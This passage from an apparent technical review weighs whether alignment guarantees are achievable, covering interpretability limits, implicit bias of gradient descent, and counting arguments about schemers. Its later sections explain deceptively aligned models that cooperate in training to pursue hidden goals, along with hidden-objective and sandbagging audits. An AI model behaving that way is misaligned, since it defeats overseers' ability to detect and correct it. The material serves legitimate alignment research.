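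Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models that complete computer code. They trained the models on Java and tested them on other programming languages. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same piece of code. Simplifying one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on unfamiliar languages. This is probably because the simplification keeps the features that vary most in the sample, while the network may need features that vary less when the inputs change. Adding unfamiliar inputs to the sample might reduce the gap, but the researchers would have to know which ones to add.

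These were small models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. More recent work suggests the problem also arises within a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that circuits for different variants of the same task can overlap little, and that a circuit for one variant may reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another. Yavuz found that a group of neurons in the two-step questions had similar effects when the question was reworded but much weaker effects on other questions.

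An explanation that someone can run as a program does have a useful property. Let s be the simplified model, g the original network, and D the probability that their outputs differ on an input from the deployment distribution Q. The network can do harm only where the simplified model does harm or where the two differ, so

R(g) ≤ R(s) + D.

If s is simple enough for someone to prove that it never does harm, only D remains to be estimated. We can estimate it without knowing the right answers, by running both models on inputs from Q and comparing their outputs. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on D.

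Establishing a very low limit still takes billions of comparisons, although a computer could make them without human reviewers. The simplifications in these experiments are far too inaccurate for such a limit. Disagreement on 25% of familiar inputs, as with the one attention head, would make the bound useless. If Q contains inputs that nobody can obtain or imitate, the comparison doesn't cover them, and a patched model could differ from its explanation on them.

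### What the labels leave open

Sometimes the auditor wants to know what information the network has, not only what it outputs. The usual tool is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read a particular fact from the network's internal values. The training requires examples that people have labelled correctly, which they can do only when they know the answer.

The reporter in the ELK report, which answers questions about the vault using the predictor's information, is a kind of probe. Christiano and colleagues describe how the honest reporter and its imitator would each work:

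- The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports a location that people would recognize, such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
- The human simulator uses only the video and the planned actions. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as the answer.

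The direct translator and the human simulator both give the right answer whenever people can tell what happened. If a robber leaves a fake diamond and the video looks normal, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The training examples can't include such a case unless someone knows about the theft.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If people were fooled in 1% of the training examples and labelled them wrongly, the human simulator would reproduce their mistakes and have a loss of zero, while the direct translator would have a loss of 1%. A developer who accepted only reporters with a loss below 0.5% would reject the direct translator, which is the honest reporter.

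Restricting the probe to a linear one may help, because a linear probe is too simple to work out what a person would believe and so can't be a human simulator by itself. But a capable network may already represent what people will believe, perhaps because it had to predict what they would write. A linear probe could then read off that belief instead of what is true.

Swapping internal values may not settle what a direction in the network represents. Suppose researchers find a direction that matches "the diamond is safe" in every labelled example. It might instead represent "a viewer will think the diamond is safe". To tell these apart, the researchers need examples where they know the viewer is wrong. They can stage some of these, but not any that would fool the researchers too.

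This is the original problem of alignment guarantees again, with probes in place of models.

### Blind audits

Auditing games test whether investigators can find a problem deliberately put into a model. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic ran. The developers trained a language model to exploit known errors in the systems that score a model's answers during training, and four teams then investigated the model without knowing this objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data identified it, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

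This is encouraging, but three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 19% and 99%. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the result doesn't measure interpretability alone. And they examined only one model, which they had reason to think contained something to find, so the exercise didn't test whether they could clear a safe model, as a real audit must.

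*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game closer to that task, in which auditors could not reliably tell which of several models were deliberately underperforming. In both games, people had planted the problem, so the results may not carry over to problems that arise in ordinary training.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability or any other current approach will detect deception in very capable systems with high reliability. Current interpretability methods capture only part of what a network computes, so failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. He still recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards because it may catch problems that behavioural tests miss.

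There are two good reasons to hope for more. An explanation can guide a proof that holds even if the explanation is wrong, as Gross and colleagues showed, and explanations sometimes do predict behaviour on new inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps to locate variables inside language models. These variables helped to predict how the models would do on variants of a task, including variants where other prediction methods could fail. For example, a model that can check whether a price lies between two numbers might be given prices in a new currency, such as Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, it succeeds if it assigns the new price to the same internal variable as before. An auditor could look for that variable without waiting for a wrong answer. This improves predictions about unfamiliar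 inputs, but it doesn't establish the very low failure rates that a guarantee against catastrophe needs.

### Which assumptions are easier to test

Developers can test whether an explanation is faithful to a finished network by running the network on many inputs from the deployment distribution, as long as they can obtain them. Testing an assumption about the training procedure takes as many training runs as this test takes inputs, so it requires much more compute.

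Researchers can also test linearity separately for each variable they claim to have found. They can try the map on new names or new versions of the task, and remove the directions it uses to see whether the network still works. The carry variable passed the swap test but failed the removal test, so swap accuracy alone is poor evidence. All of these tests assume that nobody has deliberately obfuscated the network.

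The assumption about labels is itself an assumption about training, so it is no easier to test. Trusting a probe on questions that people can't check means trusting gradient descent to have found the direct translator. An auditor can avoid this if the harm is visible in the output, as when a pump controller ignores a request for 0. If people can't observe the harm, as with a well-disguised theft, the auditor has to rely on the probe's inductive bias instead of the network's. The probe is smaller and takes less compute to retrain, but retraining it repeatedly doesn't help if nobody can check its answers.

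## Which low-loss models gradient descent reaches

A procedure guarantee covers only the models that training returns, so establishing one requires working out which low-loss models the procedure reaches. For neural networks, that procedure is nearly always some form of gradient descent. Researchers call gradient descent's own inductive bias implicit, because no term in the loss function expresses it.

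### Two weights and one training example

Suppose a linear model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example, the input (1, 1) with the target 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 give zero loss, so w₁ can be any number. The model outputs w₁ on the input (1, 0), which means the training data don't determine that output.

The starting weights determine which zero-loss model gradient descent on the squared error reaches. The gradient is a multiple of the training input, whose two components are equal here, so each step adds the same amount to both weights and leaves their difference unchanged. Training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). Training that starts from (5, −5) keeps the difference of 10 and ends at (6, −4). Both models have zero loss, but on the input (1, 0) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 6.

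Suppose any answer more than 0.1 from 1 is harmful on this input. If the starting weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the final answer varies around 1 with a standard deviation of s/√2. About 16% of runs return a harmful model when s = 0.1, but only two or three in a million do when s = 0.03. This is a complete procedure guarantee with a known δ, and deriving it required an exact description of the model, the optimizer, the starting weights and the data.

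### The smallest solution in linear regression

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives the general argument for linear models with at least as many weights as training examples. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero remain a weighted sum of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, the only zero-loss model of this form is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. From any other start, gradient descent reaches the zero-loss model closest to its starting point, which is why (5, −5) led to (6, −4).

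The result requires a linear model, a squared loss, a start at zero and steps small enough to converge. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) reports that it still holds with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and with random batches. It can fail with other optimizers. Suppose the only training example is the input (2, 1) with the target 5. Plain gradient descent from zero moves the weights along the direction (2, 1) and ends with weights of 2 and 1. Adam rescales each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient, so both weights take equal steps and end at about 1.67. On the input (0, 1), the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs about 1.67.

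The bias can be unsafe even when we know it precisely. In the earlier pump example with an alarm that stays silent throughout training, the gradient for the alarm's weight is always zero. Gradient descent from zero therefore leaves that weight at zero instead of the correct −5, and reliably produces a controller that ignores the alarm.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a small norm is a poor predictor of accuracy on new images. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the minimum-norm solution had a norm of about 220 and an error rate of 1.2% on new images. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%.

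### The widest margin in classification

Classifiers usually train on a different kind of loss. A linear classifier labels an input positive or negative according to the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of the input's components. The logistic loss falls as w·x moves further from zero with the correct sign, but it never reaches zero. If some set of weights classifies all the training examples correctly, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger, so they grow forever, even though only their direction affects the predicted labels.

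Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Their theorem assumes that

- the model is linear and some boundary through the origin separates the training data,
- the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss and the usual loss for language models do, and
- the optimizer is plain gradient descent with small enough steps.

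An example's effect on the weights shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident about it. So late in training, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the decision boundary, and the weights become a weighted sum of those few inputs.

The starting weights don't affect this limit. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) contrasts this with losses that reach their minimum at finite weights, such as the squared error, where the starting weights do affect the result. Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. After t steps, the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from that direction usually falls only in proportion to 1/log t. At that rate, halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps in total, and halving it again takes about a trillion.

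A finite run can therefore end far from the limit. Suppose the only training example is (1, 1) with a positive label, and the weights start at (5, −5). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 1), which also labels (0, 1) positive. The model classifies the training example correctly after one step, but it labels (0, 1) positive only once the second weight rises above zero. With a step size of 0.1, that takes about 110,000 steps, or about 2.4 billion if the weights start at (10, −10). Until then the model labels (0, 1) negative, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem only describes the limit.

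Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data. Between passes 50 and 4,000, the error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on those images more than doubled. The theory predicts this, because larger weights make the model more confident about its remaining mistakes. A developer who stopped when the held-out loss began to rise would have had a less accurate model.

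The theory has been harder to extend to deep networks. Soudry and colleagues cover the case in which only one layer is trained and, after some point, none of the network's rectified linear units switches on or off. *Position* (2026) describes a 2020 extension by Lyu and Li to homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the weights scales the output by a fixed power. Lyu and Li also observed margins growing in small image classifiers. An alignment guarantee depends on which functions training prefers, but Soudry and colleagues point out that many different functions can share the largest margin in a nonlinear network, and that it isn't generally clear how a preference among weights translates into a preference among functions.

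### Low-degree answers on combinations never seen

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) give the most direct results on unfamiliar inputs in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. They train a model on all strings of bits (each +1 or −1) except those with certain combinations of bits, then examine what it outputs on the missing strings.

Any function of such bits is a weighted sum of products of bits. The degree of a product is the number of bits in it. Among the functions that fit the training data, exactly one puts as little weight as possible on the highest-degree products, then as little as possible on the next highest, and so on. Abbe and colleagues call this function the min-degree interpolator, and they find that several kinds of model learn it or something close to it.

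They illustrate this with three voters, who could equally be three sensors on the pump. Each sensor outputs +1 for "keep running" or −1 for "shut down", and the controller should follow the majority, which is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

Suppose sensors 1 and 2 never both call for a shutdown in training. Then this function fits the data equally well:

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

This function has degree 2 instead of 3, so it is the min-degree interpolator. When sensors 1 and 2 output −1 and sensor 3 outputs +1, the majority vote is to shut down the pump, but this function outputs +1 and the pump keeps running. The bias towards simple functions causes this failure.

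Abbe and colleagues prove the result for random features models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer stays at its random starting values. Training adjusts the output weights, starting from zero, under a squared loss. The theorem applies in the limit of many hidden units and long inputs, when the target depends on a small, fixed number of input bits. It also restricts the activation function. Squaring, for example, gives single bits no priority over products of two bits, and the usual rectified linear unit has a weaker form of the bias.

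Their two other theorems concern linear networks and cover only a single bit that never changes in training. If the starting weights are small enough, the trained network gives that bit almost no weight, so it would also ignore the silent alarm. For fully connected networks, they prove this result only with two layers, and the second layer must start out larger than the first.

The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained small encoder-only transformers, which process the whole input at once, on 15-bit inputs with three target functions, repeating each experiment ten times. The transformers learned functions very close to the min-degree interpolator. Current chatbots process text from left to right, and Abbe and colleagues report that the bias may persist or fade under that restriction, or when the target depends on many bits. Very large learning rates can also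 weaken the bias.

When the bias does hold, the errors can be very large. Suppose the target is the product of all 15 bits, which is always +1 or −1, and the training data contains every string with at most ten −1s. By another of their theorems, the min-degree interpolator has an average squared error of more than a million over all strings, even though it fits the 94% of them in the training data perfectly.

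### Networks that fit random labels

The hypothesis class alone doesn't explain why neural networks do well on new inputs, so a guarantee may need to account for the optimizer too. Zhang and colleagues showed this by training a network with about 1.65 million parameters on 50,000 small images in ten categories. With the true labels, the network got 100% of the training images and 85.8% of new images right. They then replaced all the labels with random ones and trained the same network again with the same settings. It still got 100% of the training labels right after only slightly more training time, but its accuracy on new images fell to 9.8%, which is no better than guessing.

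A bound that depends only on the model class and the number of examples is the same whether the network is trained on true or random labels. The network trained on random labels has a gap of 90 percentage points between its accuracy on training images and on new ones, so the bound must be at least that large and can't explain the 14-point gap with true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues similarly against the suggestion that these networks effectively belong to a simple class despite their many parameters. If they did, they should have failed to fit the random labels.

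Explicit regularization doesn't explain the difference either. Removing both the weight penalty and the random cropping of images lowered accuracy on new images only from 89.1% to 85.8%. The effect was larger on a dataset of 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories, where removing all regularization lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, still well above the 0.1% expected from guessing. The network also fitted 95.2% of random labels on that dataset.

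### Bad minima within reach

A network that fits random labels doesn't fit the true ones, so it isn't in the low-loss set for the real task. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained networks on randomly labelled copies of the training images, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for ordinary training on the true labels. Nearly every network fitted the true labels perfectly, which placed it in the low-loss set. The table shows one architecture's accuracy on new images, depending on the starting weights and on what they added to plain stochastic gradient descent.

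| Training on the true labels | From random weights | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With altered copies of the images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With altered copies and the penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

The two networks in the top row get the same training images right, but one makes almost three times as many mistakes on new images. On a dataset with 100 categories, the difference was as large as 40 percentage points. Plain training from the bad start stopped at a nearby solution, as with the start at (5, −5). It changed the weights by only about a fifth of their overall size, whereas training from a random start changed them by nearly their whole size.

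Any one of the additions prevented most of the damage. Momentum was among the most effective, even though it does not change the solution in linear regression. The linear theory is therefore an unreliable guide to which details matter in deep networks.

Someone had to construct this starting point deliberately, and training from random starting points reliably avoids such solutions. But fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network, so a guarantee about a fine-tuning procedure has to specify that network as well as the training recipe.

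### The optimizer or the volume of parameter space

Researchers disagree about how much gradient descent contributes to good generalization. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that networks generalize well because good solutions take up more of the space of possible weights. This space has one dimension per weight, and if most of the region that fits the training data consists of good models, almost any method of finding a point in that region will return one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes their tests of methods that don't use gradients. One of these, "Guess & Check", draws random weights until the training loss is low enough. The resulting networks generalized about as well as those from gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks.

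For the model with two weights, the two explanations give the same result. If we draw both weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, and keep only the pairs that add up to 2, the answer on (1, 0) varies around 1 with standard deviation s/√2, as it did for gradient descent from a random start. In this case gradient descent adds no bias beyond the one in the starting distribution.

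*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares how often stochastic gradient descent (SGD) returns each function that fits the training data with that function's Bayesian posterior probability, which is how often random weights that fit the data would compute it. The two were strongly correlated in several standard architectures and datasets. The paper concludes that SGD is not the main source of the networks' inductive bias, though it allows that the choice of optimizer may have smaller effects.

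The match need not be exact. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave like a sampler of this kind if the noise in its gradients were the same everywhere and in every direction, but a real network's noise may not be uniform in this way. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) tries to separate the influence of SGD from that of the architecture in networks with many more parameters than they need, and *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies the question theoretically.

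*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the bias more specifically to how the architecture turns weights into functions. The results of Chiang and colleagues still hold with a different loss function, but they disappear with an architecture designed without a bias toward simple functions. Ordinary architectures also have bad low-loss solutions, but random sampling is unlikely to find them. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* starts from a trained network, such as a language model with 31 million parameters, and estimates how likely randomly drawn starting weights are to give nearly the same outputs.

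The volume side gained a theorem in October 2026. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a learner that picks weights uniformly at random, within fixed limits, from all those that fit the training data to a chosen precision. Nobody could run it in practice, but it has no preference among weights at all. Suppose a small network, with width w and depth d, approximates the true function closely enough. If the learner uses a larger network with width W and depth D, then with high probability its error rate on new inputs is at most about

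wdWD/n

after n examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a true function that needs a width of 10 and a depth of 3, and a learner with a width of 1,000 and a depth of 10, the numerator is 300,000. The larger network has over nine million weights.

The proof uses the fact that a large network can reproduce a small one in a vast number of ways, since many of its weights can vary without affecting the output. When the small network is a good one, these copies take up far more of the space of possible weights than the bad models that also fit the data. Buzaglo and colleagues had already shown this for weights restricted to a finite set of values. Madhow and Wang extend it to continuous weights, where each copy must also tolerate small changes to its weights, and to data with some wrong labels. If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, the error rate of a network of width W can be as high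 as about Wε. With a width of 1,000 and one wrong label in 10,000, the error rate could reach about 10%.

This is good evidence that networks don't need a clever optimizer to do well on new inputs from the training distribution P, but it leaves open whether they need one for inputs outside P. Suppose the two-weight learner picks uniformly from the pairs of weights between −10 and 10 that add up to 2. It is right on every input whose two components are equal, which is all the training example covers. On (1, 0), its answer is equally likely to be anything between −8 and 10. Gradient descent from small starting weights gives an answer close to 1, so the optimizer and its starting point matter here.

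The dispute affects how much evidence a developer has to collect. If volume in parameter space determines what a network does on unfamiliar inputs, tests of networks trained with one optimizer are also evidence about networks trained with another, as long as the architecture stays the same. If the optimizer determines this behavior, the developer has to run new tests each time the optimizer changes. The dispute also underlies arguments about whether training would produce a model that only pretends to be aligned.

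### Trading accuracy for simplicity

Volume can also outweigh a difference in training loss. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes when this happens for a Bayesian learner. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to alignment.

Take a small region of weight space around a low-loss solution. Its free energy is the negative logarithm of its weight in the Bayesian posterior, before normalization, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. For large n it is approximately

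nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss per example. The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures the complexity of the solution. Simple solutions sit in broad basins, where many nearby weights do almost as well, and they have a low λ. The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes complexity. Since n grows much faster than log n, accuracy wins in the end, but it may take a lot of data.

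Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0 and a λ of 100. With 10,000 examples, the free energies are

- 100 + 92 = 192 for the simple solution, and
- 0 + 921 = 921 for the complex one.

The learner overwhelmingly prefers the simple solution, even though the complex one fits the data perfectly. The two are equal when 0.01n = 90 log n, which happens at about 104,000 examples. The switch is then abrupt. A thousand examples beyond that point, the odds are already about 9,000 to one in favour of the complex solution. (The formula leaves out smaller terms, which could move the threshold somewhat.)

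A loss of 0.01 could come from a controller that handles ordinary requests perfectly but mishandles emergencies, if one training input in a thousand is an emergency and each mistake incurs a loss of 10. If only one in 10,000 is an emergency, the loss is 0.001 and the learner needs about 1.26 million examples before it favors the controller that handles both. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about such cases because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so training may favor a model that follows a simpler rule even when only the aligned model has the lowest possible loss. They add that compressing a model to run on small devices could make this worse, because compression trades accuracy for simplicity.

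When two solutions have the same loss, only complexity matters. If a patched model's exception raises λ by 1, then after a million examples the patched model is about a million times less probable than the original. This gives some support to expecting training to remove arbitrary exceptions, such as the reporter answering "banana" in 2022. But the same calculation works against a safe model if its good behaviour is the exception. A controller that slows the pump when the alarm sounds is more complex than one that ignores the alarm, and if the alarm never sounds in training, no amount of data will offset that added complexity.

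These results are about Bayesian posteriors, and SGD doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesize that training steps act similarly to n, so training moves from simpler solutions to more complex ones. They cite a 2025 experiment in which Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers to do linear regression from examples in their input. The transformers first approached a solution that worked on new problems, then moved to a more complex one that had memorized the training problems. This order fits the hypothesis, and in this case the simpler solution was better. But this is one artificial task, and nobody has shown that the formula predicts when a large language model would switch.

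### The distance to frontier training

None of these theorems establishes what a large transformer trained with an optimizer like Adam will do on off-distribution inputs. Developers use adaptive optimizers, and Soudry and colleagues observed that these reach a different limit from the maximum-margin one. Later work found that for some adaptive methods the limit can depend on the starting weights and the step size. The theorems for gradient descent assume linear models or very simple networks, and those for random sampling and Bayesian learning describe a different learner. Most of the theorems also describe a limit (infinite width, infinite time or vanishingly small starting weights) that real training runs are far from reaching.

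AISI describes a significant gap between theory and typical training setups. It says theorists can't yet fully explain even basic practices such as the choice of batch size, the use of momentum and the normalization of values inside the network. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, adds a further difficulty because the training data change as the model does. AISI would like guarantees for agents that can run on frontier-scale hardware, but knows of no earlier work on this question.

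Developers can still use the theorems to decide what to test. *Position* recommends deriving a prediction from a simplified analysis and then looking for signs of it in complex models. For example, developers could leave a combination of conditions out of the training data, train several models, and check whether they follow the low-degree rule when that combination occurs. If they do, that is evidence that the training procedure favors such rules, at least for that architecture and that kind of gap in the data.

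For now, the theory is more useful for predicting failures than for ruling them out. Several of the results imply that a signal that never varies in training, like the pump's silent alarm, will have little or no influence on the trained model.

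## Whether counting unsafe solutions shows which one training picks

The patched-model argument proves that unsafe low-loss models exist, but the theorems about gradient descent are too narrow to settle whether training a large network would return one. Some researchers have tried to answer this by counting. They argue that if far more unsafe models than safe ones fit the training data, training will probably return an unsafe one. The best-known version concerns scheming. A schemer is an AI that has its own goal and behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue that goal later. Hubinger calls such a model deceptively aligned.

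### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, set out the counting argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. Belrose and Pope (2024) quote and dispute it in their essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*.

In the strict version of the counting argument, a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to get a high reward in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it earns the reward only as a means to that goal. So more possible schemers than non-schemers get a high reward, and other things being equal we should expect training to select a schemer.

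Carlsmith explains this version without endorsing it, and he cautions against treating all the models as equally likely without reasoning about the network's actual prior. He finds a "hazy" version more convincing. It holds that a model could seemingly end up scheming in many ways and still get a high reward, provided that scheming really would serve its long-term goals. He concludes that the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training wouldn't select a schemer, though he admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

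What the strict version leaves out is easy to write down. For any training procedure, the odds that it returns a schemer are

(number of schemers ÷ number of non-schemers) × (average probability of returning a given schemer ÷ average probability of returning a given non-schemer).

The argument gives the first ratio and assumes the second is about 1. For the pump, the first ratio is 18 to 1, but the second is zero if the procedure always returns the lowest-degree polynomial.

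### The same count applied to overfitting

A model overfits if it does well on its training data but badly on new inputs from the same source. Belrose and Pope point out that a network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new inputs, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on them. So there are "more" overfitting networks, and by Carlsmith's strict reasoning we should expect training to produce one.

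They illustrate this with a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that fit all 992 training problems is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. A function chosen at random from these would solve about one new problem in 20,000, yet trained networks generalize. The count also implies that larger networks should do worse, since they can represent more functions, but wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones.

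Experiments that started from random labels showed that networks can also represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced more of these functions by rewarding networks for failing on a validation set. In one case, many of these bad solutions lay close to the solution ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of the test examples right.

This convincingly refutes the strict argument when it counts functions, because gradient descent plainly doesn't pick uniformly among the functions that fit. It is much weaker evidence that training avoids schemers. A test on fresh inputs from the training distribution P exposes an overfitting model, but a schemer passes that test as easily as an aligned model does. Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that training performance predicts test performance well even when the test set looks fairly different.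 But those test sets gave the model no chance to take over anything, which is when a schemer's behaviour would change.

Belrose and Pope blame both counting arguments on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. The rule works for dice because people build dice to make it work. Elsewhere its answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. One of the paradoxes they mention, Bertrand's, asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is

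- 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random,
- 1/2 if we choose a random point on a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, and
- 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

The same problem arises with the pump. If we treat the nineteen polynomials that fit as equally likely, the probability of an unsafe controller is 18/19. If we instead treat their two degrees, one and three, as equally likely, the probability is 1/2.

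### What to count instead

Hubinger agrees that counting functions is a mistake, but he says he never meant to count them. In the discussion of the essay, he argues that the right things to count are programs, or settings of a network's weights, and that counting these correctly predicts that networks generalize.

Take a set of points that lie on a straight line. There is one line through them, while a function that memorizes the points can do anything elsewhere. Suppose every program is 100 bits long, the line needs only 20 of those bits, and each of 2⁴⁰ memorizing functions needs 70. The unused bits can take any value, so 2⁸⁰ programs compute the line. Each memorizing function has 2³⁰ programs, which makes 2⁷⁰ in total. The line wins by about a thousand to one, even though there are a trillion memorizing functions. (The theorem about large networks containing vast numbers of copies of a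 small one uses the same idea.)

This saves the method but removes most of its intuitive appeal. It is easy to believe that more goals lead to scheming than to good behaviour. Whether more settings of the weights do is an empirical question that nobody can answer by reflection, and the answer could be no. Hubinger himself says that researchers don't understand the space of weights well enough to do the count.

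Carlsmith defends the hazy version differently. Suppose Bob ate at a restaurant on Saturday, in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, it seems reasonable to think he probably ate at a Chinese one. Then we learn that Bob played golf the week before, in a city with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Counting would have led us to expect a cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't think we should now be confident that Bob avoided Chinese food. Similarly, someone who knew nothing about gradient descent could reasonably have worried about overfitting, and the fact that this worry proved wrong doesn't show that the worry about scheming is wrong too.

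I find this persuasive as a defence of being uncertain, but it also shows how weak the hazy argument is. As Carlsmith accepts, evidence about what Bob likes would quickly outweigh the number of restaurants. For example, if gradient descent avoids overfitting because it favours simple functions, the question becomes whether schemers are simple.

### Three models that look alike in training

Hubinger (2022) takes up that question in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a talk. He assumes that training is varied and difficult enough that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its trainers want. Three kinds of model then perform perfectly:

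- An internally aligned model has the trainers' goal built in.
- A corrigibly aligned model has a goal of finding out what the trainers want and doing it.
- A deceptively aligned model wants something else and does what the trainers want in order to get through training.

No test of behaviour in training can separate the safe solutions from the unsafe ones, so which one training picks depends on inductive bias. Hubinger compares this to a classifier trained on blue examples of one shape and red examples of another. If the colours are then swapped, the classifier could go by either colour or shape. Hubinger says it always goes by colour, because that rule is easier to learn by gradient descent.

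He thinks continued training in deployment doesn't avoid the problem. He counts everything as training until the model first has a chance to do something catastrophic that its overseers couldn't correct in time.

Hubinger then analyses two extremes. Under high path dependence, separate training runs can end in very different models, so the outcome depends on the route each run takes. Under low path dependence, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution. He expects the truth to lie between the two, but in 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence, partly because of evidence that random sampling of weights and gradient descent tend to find the same functions.

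Path dependence also affects what a developer can learn from a single network. If it is low, a given training recipe produces a schemer either almost always or almost never, so a reliable verdict on one network would carry over to others trained the same way. If it is high, runs of the same recipe can turn out differently, and the verdict on one network may not hold for the next.

### The route through training

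For the case of high path dependence, Hubinger asks how many changes gradient descent must make to reach each kind of model, and how much each change improves performance. All three routes start from a model with rough proxies for the intended goal. In one experiment, for example, an agent played a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin.

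To become internally aligned, the model must acquire a perfect version of the goal before it understands that it is in training. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely because each refinement of its proxies for the goal brings a smaller gain than the last, and early in training a model usually gains more from learning about the world.

In a corrigibly aligned model, gradient descent replaces the proxies with a pointer to the model's own understanding of what the trainers want. The model then doesn't need a perfect copy of the goal, but the pointer has to be right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but sometimes a person. Correcting every such error in the pointer takes a long series of small steps.

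The deceptive route needs only one kind of change, extending the proxies into the future. A model whose goal is to collect coins for all time, and that understands training, can work out that it should cooperate now and collect coins later. It immediately uses everything it knows about what the trainers want, so its performance jumps. After that, its real goal no longer affects the loss, and nothing in training except regularization pushes that goal in any direction.

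The weak point is the claim that this change is small. Hubinger doesn't measure how much the weights would have to change for a model to connect a new long-term goal to accurate reasoning about its own training and act on the result consistently. He also makes an exception for simple objectives, guessing that pretraining on text prediction wouldn't produce deceptive models because prediction is an easy goal to acquire. He was more worried about later training on complicated goals such as human approval.

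### Simplicity and speed

If path dependence is low, the route training takes doesn't matter, so Hubinger compares the finished algorithms. An algorithm is simpler, in his sense, if it takes less code to specify in the weights. He imagines each model as a picture of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. All three models need the first two parts to perform well, so those parts are roughly the same and the models differ in their goals.

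The internally aligned model has to store the whole training objective, and the corrigibly aligned one has to store an adequate pointer to it. The deceptive model can store whichever long-term goal is shortest and work out the rest when it runs. Suppose the objective takes 500 bits, the pointer 60 and the deceptive model's goal 20, and each extra bit halves a model's prior weight. The deceptive model then has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times the weight of the corrigible one. Making the training objective more complicated lengthens both the objective and the pointer but leaves the deceptive model's goal the same length.

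A bias towards fast algorithms would instead favour the aligned models. On each input, the deceptive model needs extra computation to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should cooperate.

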